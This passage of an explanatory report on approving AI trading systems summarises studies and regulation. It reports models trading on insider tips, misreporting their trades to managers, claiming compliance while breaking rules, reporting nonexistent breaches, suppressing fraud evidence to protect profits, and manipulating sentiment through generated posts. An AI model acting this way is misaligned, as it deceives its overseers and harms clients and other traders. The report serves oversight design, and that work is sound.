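A program can also manipulate a market without using orders. In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd (2025) gave a learning trader a second output, a mood between very negative and very positive. A small language model turned this mood into social media posts, and another trader bought or sold according to the mood of the posts it read. The learning trader had no information about what the second output did, but its average daily profit across nine securities rose from $533 to $803. The results varied widely, and Byrd measured them on the same data the program had trained on, so the gain might be smaller on new data. A firm that checked only the program's orders would miss any misleading posts.

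### The insider-trading test

Unlike Q-learning programs, language models are usually trained on a good deal of text about financial crime, but a 2023 experiment showed that this does not always prevent them from committing it. Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn put GPT-4 in charge of investments at an imaginary firm. According to Fortune (2023), the model first rejected trading on a secret tip about a merger as too risky. It made the trade after receiving a message that the firm might fail and that everyone was counting on the model. Its report to its manager then attributed the trade to market information.

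Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, objects that the researchers supplied the role, the objective and the pressure, so the experiment doesn't show that the model had deceptive aims of its own. This is a fair criticism of some conclusions people drew about AI, but it matters less to someone approving an agent, because a trading firm also gives its agent a role and a profit target, and a bad quarter may put it under pressure.

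In *Minor Wording Changes Produce Major Shifts in AI Behavior*, Henselmans and Prinzhorn (2025) repeated the test on seven later models, using 36 variations in wording, names and formatting, with 300 runs of each. GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B and Claude 4 Sonnet always refused to trade on the tip. The other four often traded on it, at rates that changed with trivial details. Llama 3.3 broke the law in 88% of runs when the firm was called Phoenix Asset Management, but in 43% when it was called Meridian Partners.

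The models' settings also affected the results. Henselmans and Prinzhorn's *Low Temperature Evaluations* (2025) varied the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. DeepSeek and Qwen models made the illegal trade in about 3–5% of runs at a temperature of 0 and in 30–50% at 0.7. Testing a single wording at a single setting would have been a poor basis for approving one of these models.

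Tests of newer models have covered more ordinary rules. *ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave models rules such as a ban on selling shares bought the same day, and a separate program rejected any order that broke them or that the account could not support. It rejected 8.9% of GPT-6 Astra's orders, 11.5% of Claude Fable's and 18.9% of Kimi K3's. The models could not have avoided every rejection, because their instructions left out some of the account details needed to check an order. GPT-6 Astra had 3.2% of its orders rejected when its instructions gave it a conservative persona, compared with 14.6% when they gave it an aggressive one. Approval therefore covers the instructions about appetite for risk, and changing them should count as a material change.

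An agent can also serve its firm too faithfully. Rivasseau and Fung (2026) tested 16 models in *I must delete the evidence*. Most chose to suppress evidence of fraud and harm to protect a company's profits, although some refused.

### How much these systems trade

ESMA reported in February 2026 that some firms use neural networks, generative AI and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards) to produce trading signals, such as a forecast that a share will rise. Conventional algorithms then turn these signals into orders, often with no human intervention, so AI already influences live trading in Europe.

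ESMA's briefing doesn't say how common this is. Its survey, presented in *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026), received 728 responses in the third quarter of 2025. According to Finance Magnates' *Finance Firms Keep 87% of AI Use Cases Internal*, 395 of these firms reported 847 uses of AI, 87% of them internal. An internal use could be a trading model or a tool that summarises e-mails, so this figure gives little information about trading. Only 12% of the respondents had more than 250 staff, and 44% were in Portugal or Malta, so the survey may also represent the largest trading firms poorly.

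Brokers have begun to let AI agents place and cancel customers' orders, according to *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026). In its tests, the only conduct alerts set off by two Claude models with legitimate tasks were for trading with their own orders. No regulator or central bank appears to have published the share of live orders that comes from such agents or from programs that learn while they trade.

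### Explainability and the EU AI Act

Neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 specifically addresses AI, so ESMA applies their general duties to it. RTS 6 requires compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of how their firm's algorithms work. ESMA concludes that algorithms should be explainable, and that firms must be able to explain how AI affects the algorithms' decisions. It also wants national regulators to check how firms cover AI in their annual self-assessments.

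ESMA doesn't define "explainable". Staff could test the broker's frozen network by doubling the market volume and checking whether the network buys twice as fast, but the result would apply only to the conditions they tried. An explanation of a program that keeps learning may describe a version that no longer exists.

A language model can explain its decisions in fluent English, but a wrong explanation may be worse than none. In one of Luo and colleagues' examples, an older DeepSeek model wrote that a share had risen 15.4%, above a 10% daily limit. It then wrote that its order complied with all the rules and tried to sell at the forbidden price. In *LiveMACE* (2026), a trading agent reported nonexistent breaches of its position limits and coherently explained how it was correcting them. Luo and colleagues also asked models to judge other models' orders. Claude Fable accepted more rule-breaking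 orders when it could read the trader's reasons, and an instruction to check the rules explicitly reduced this error.

The EU's AI Act, its general law on AI, adds little to the approval of trading systems. It requires an assessment of high-risk systems before they go on the market, but AI-based algorithmic trading is not currently on the high-risk list, which is reviewed annually. A system that deals directly with people may have to disclose that it is AI. Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence* therefore advises firms to address AI specifically in the self-assessment that RTS 6 already requires. US guidance on bank models does not cover generative or agentic AI. *Artificial Insider* (2026), a legal note, recommends that financial institutions write their own policies on insider trading by AI, because existing duties don't cover all the risks.

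### Approving limits instead of behaviour

Reviewers can limit a system's trading even when they can't predict its trades. A firm might allow an agent to trade shares in only 50 large companies, hold at most $1 million of shares and send at most 500 orders a day, and require it to stop after losing $20,000. Reviewers can understand these limits, staff can test the controls that enforce them, and the limits stay the same as the system changes. ESMA advises firms to consider the risks of AI-generated signals when they design such controls.

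But limits don't determine what the system does within them. Mizuta's program traded one share at a time, so a limit on order size would not have stopped it. Byrd's program spoofed while keeping to a fixed holding of shares. A loss limit is even less useful against manipulation, because successful manipulation makes money for the firm at other traders' expense. Someone who approves only the limits hasn't considered whether the trades are lawful or what the client wanted.

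Firms can partly answer this objection by limiting the kinds of action an algorithm can take as well as the amounts it can trade. In Byrd's market, the learner that could not place waiting bids could not spoof, and it earned about four-fifths as much as the honest hand-written strategy. The same restriction might suit an agent that buys shares to hold for months, but a market maker has to place and cancel waiting orders all day.

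A firm can also keep the learning out of production. A copy of the program learns from each day's trading, and the firm tests the copy and releases it as a frozen version. The live program then adapts a few days late, which may be expensive in a fast-changing market, but somebody has approved the version that is trading. Similarly, a language model can write its strategy as ordinary code, which people can read, test and, if necessary, reject before it trades. However, there may be hundreds of strategies to review, and the one that performs best in tests may only have been lucky.

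If an agent trades slowly enough, the firm can go back to approving each order. Reviewing 20 proposed trades for ten minutes each would take one person three hours and 20 minutes. Fluent explanations may persuade people as easily as one persuaded Claude Fable, so the approver should check the price, the size and the client's instructions before reading the agent's reasons.
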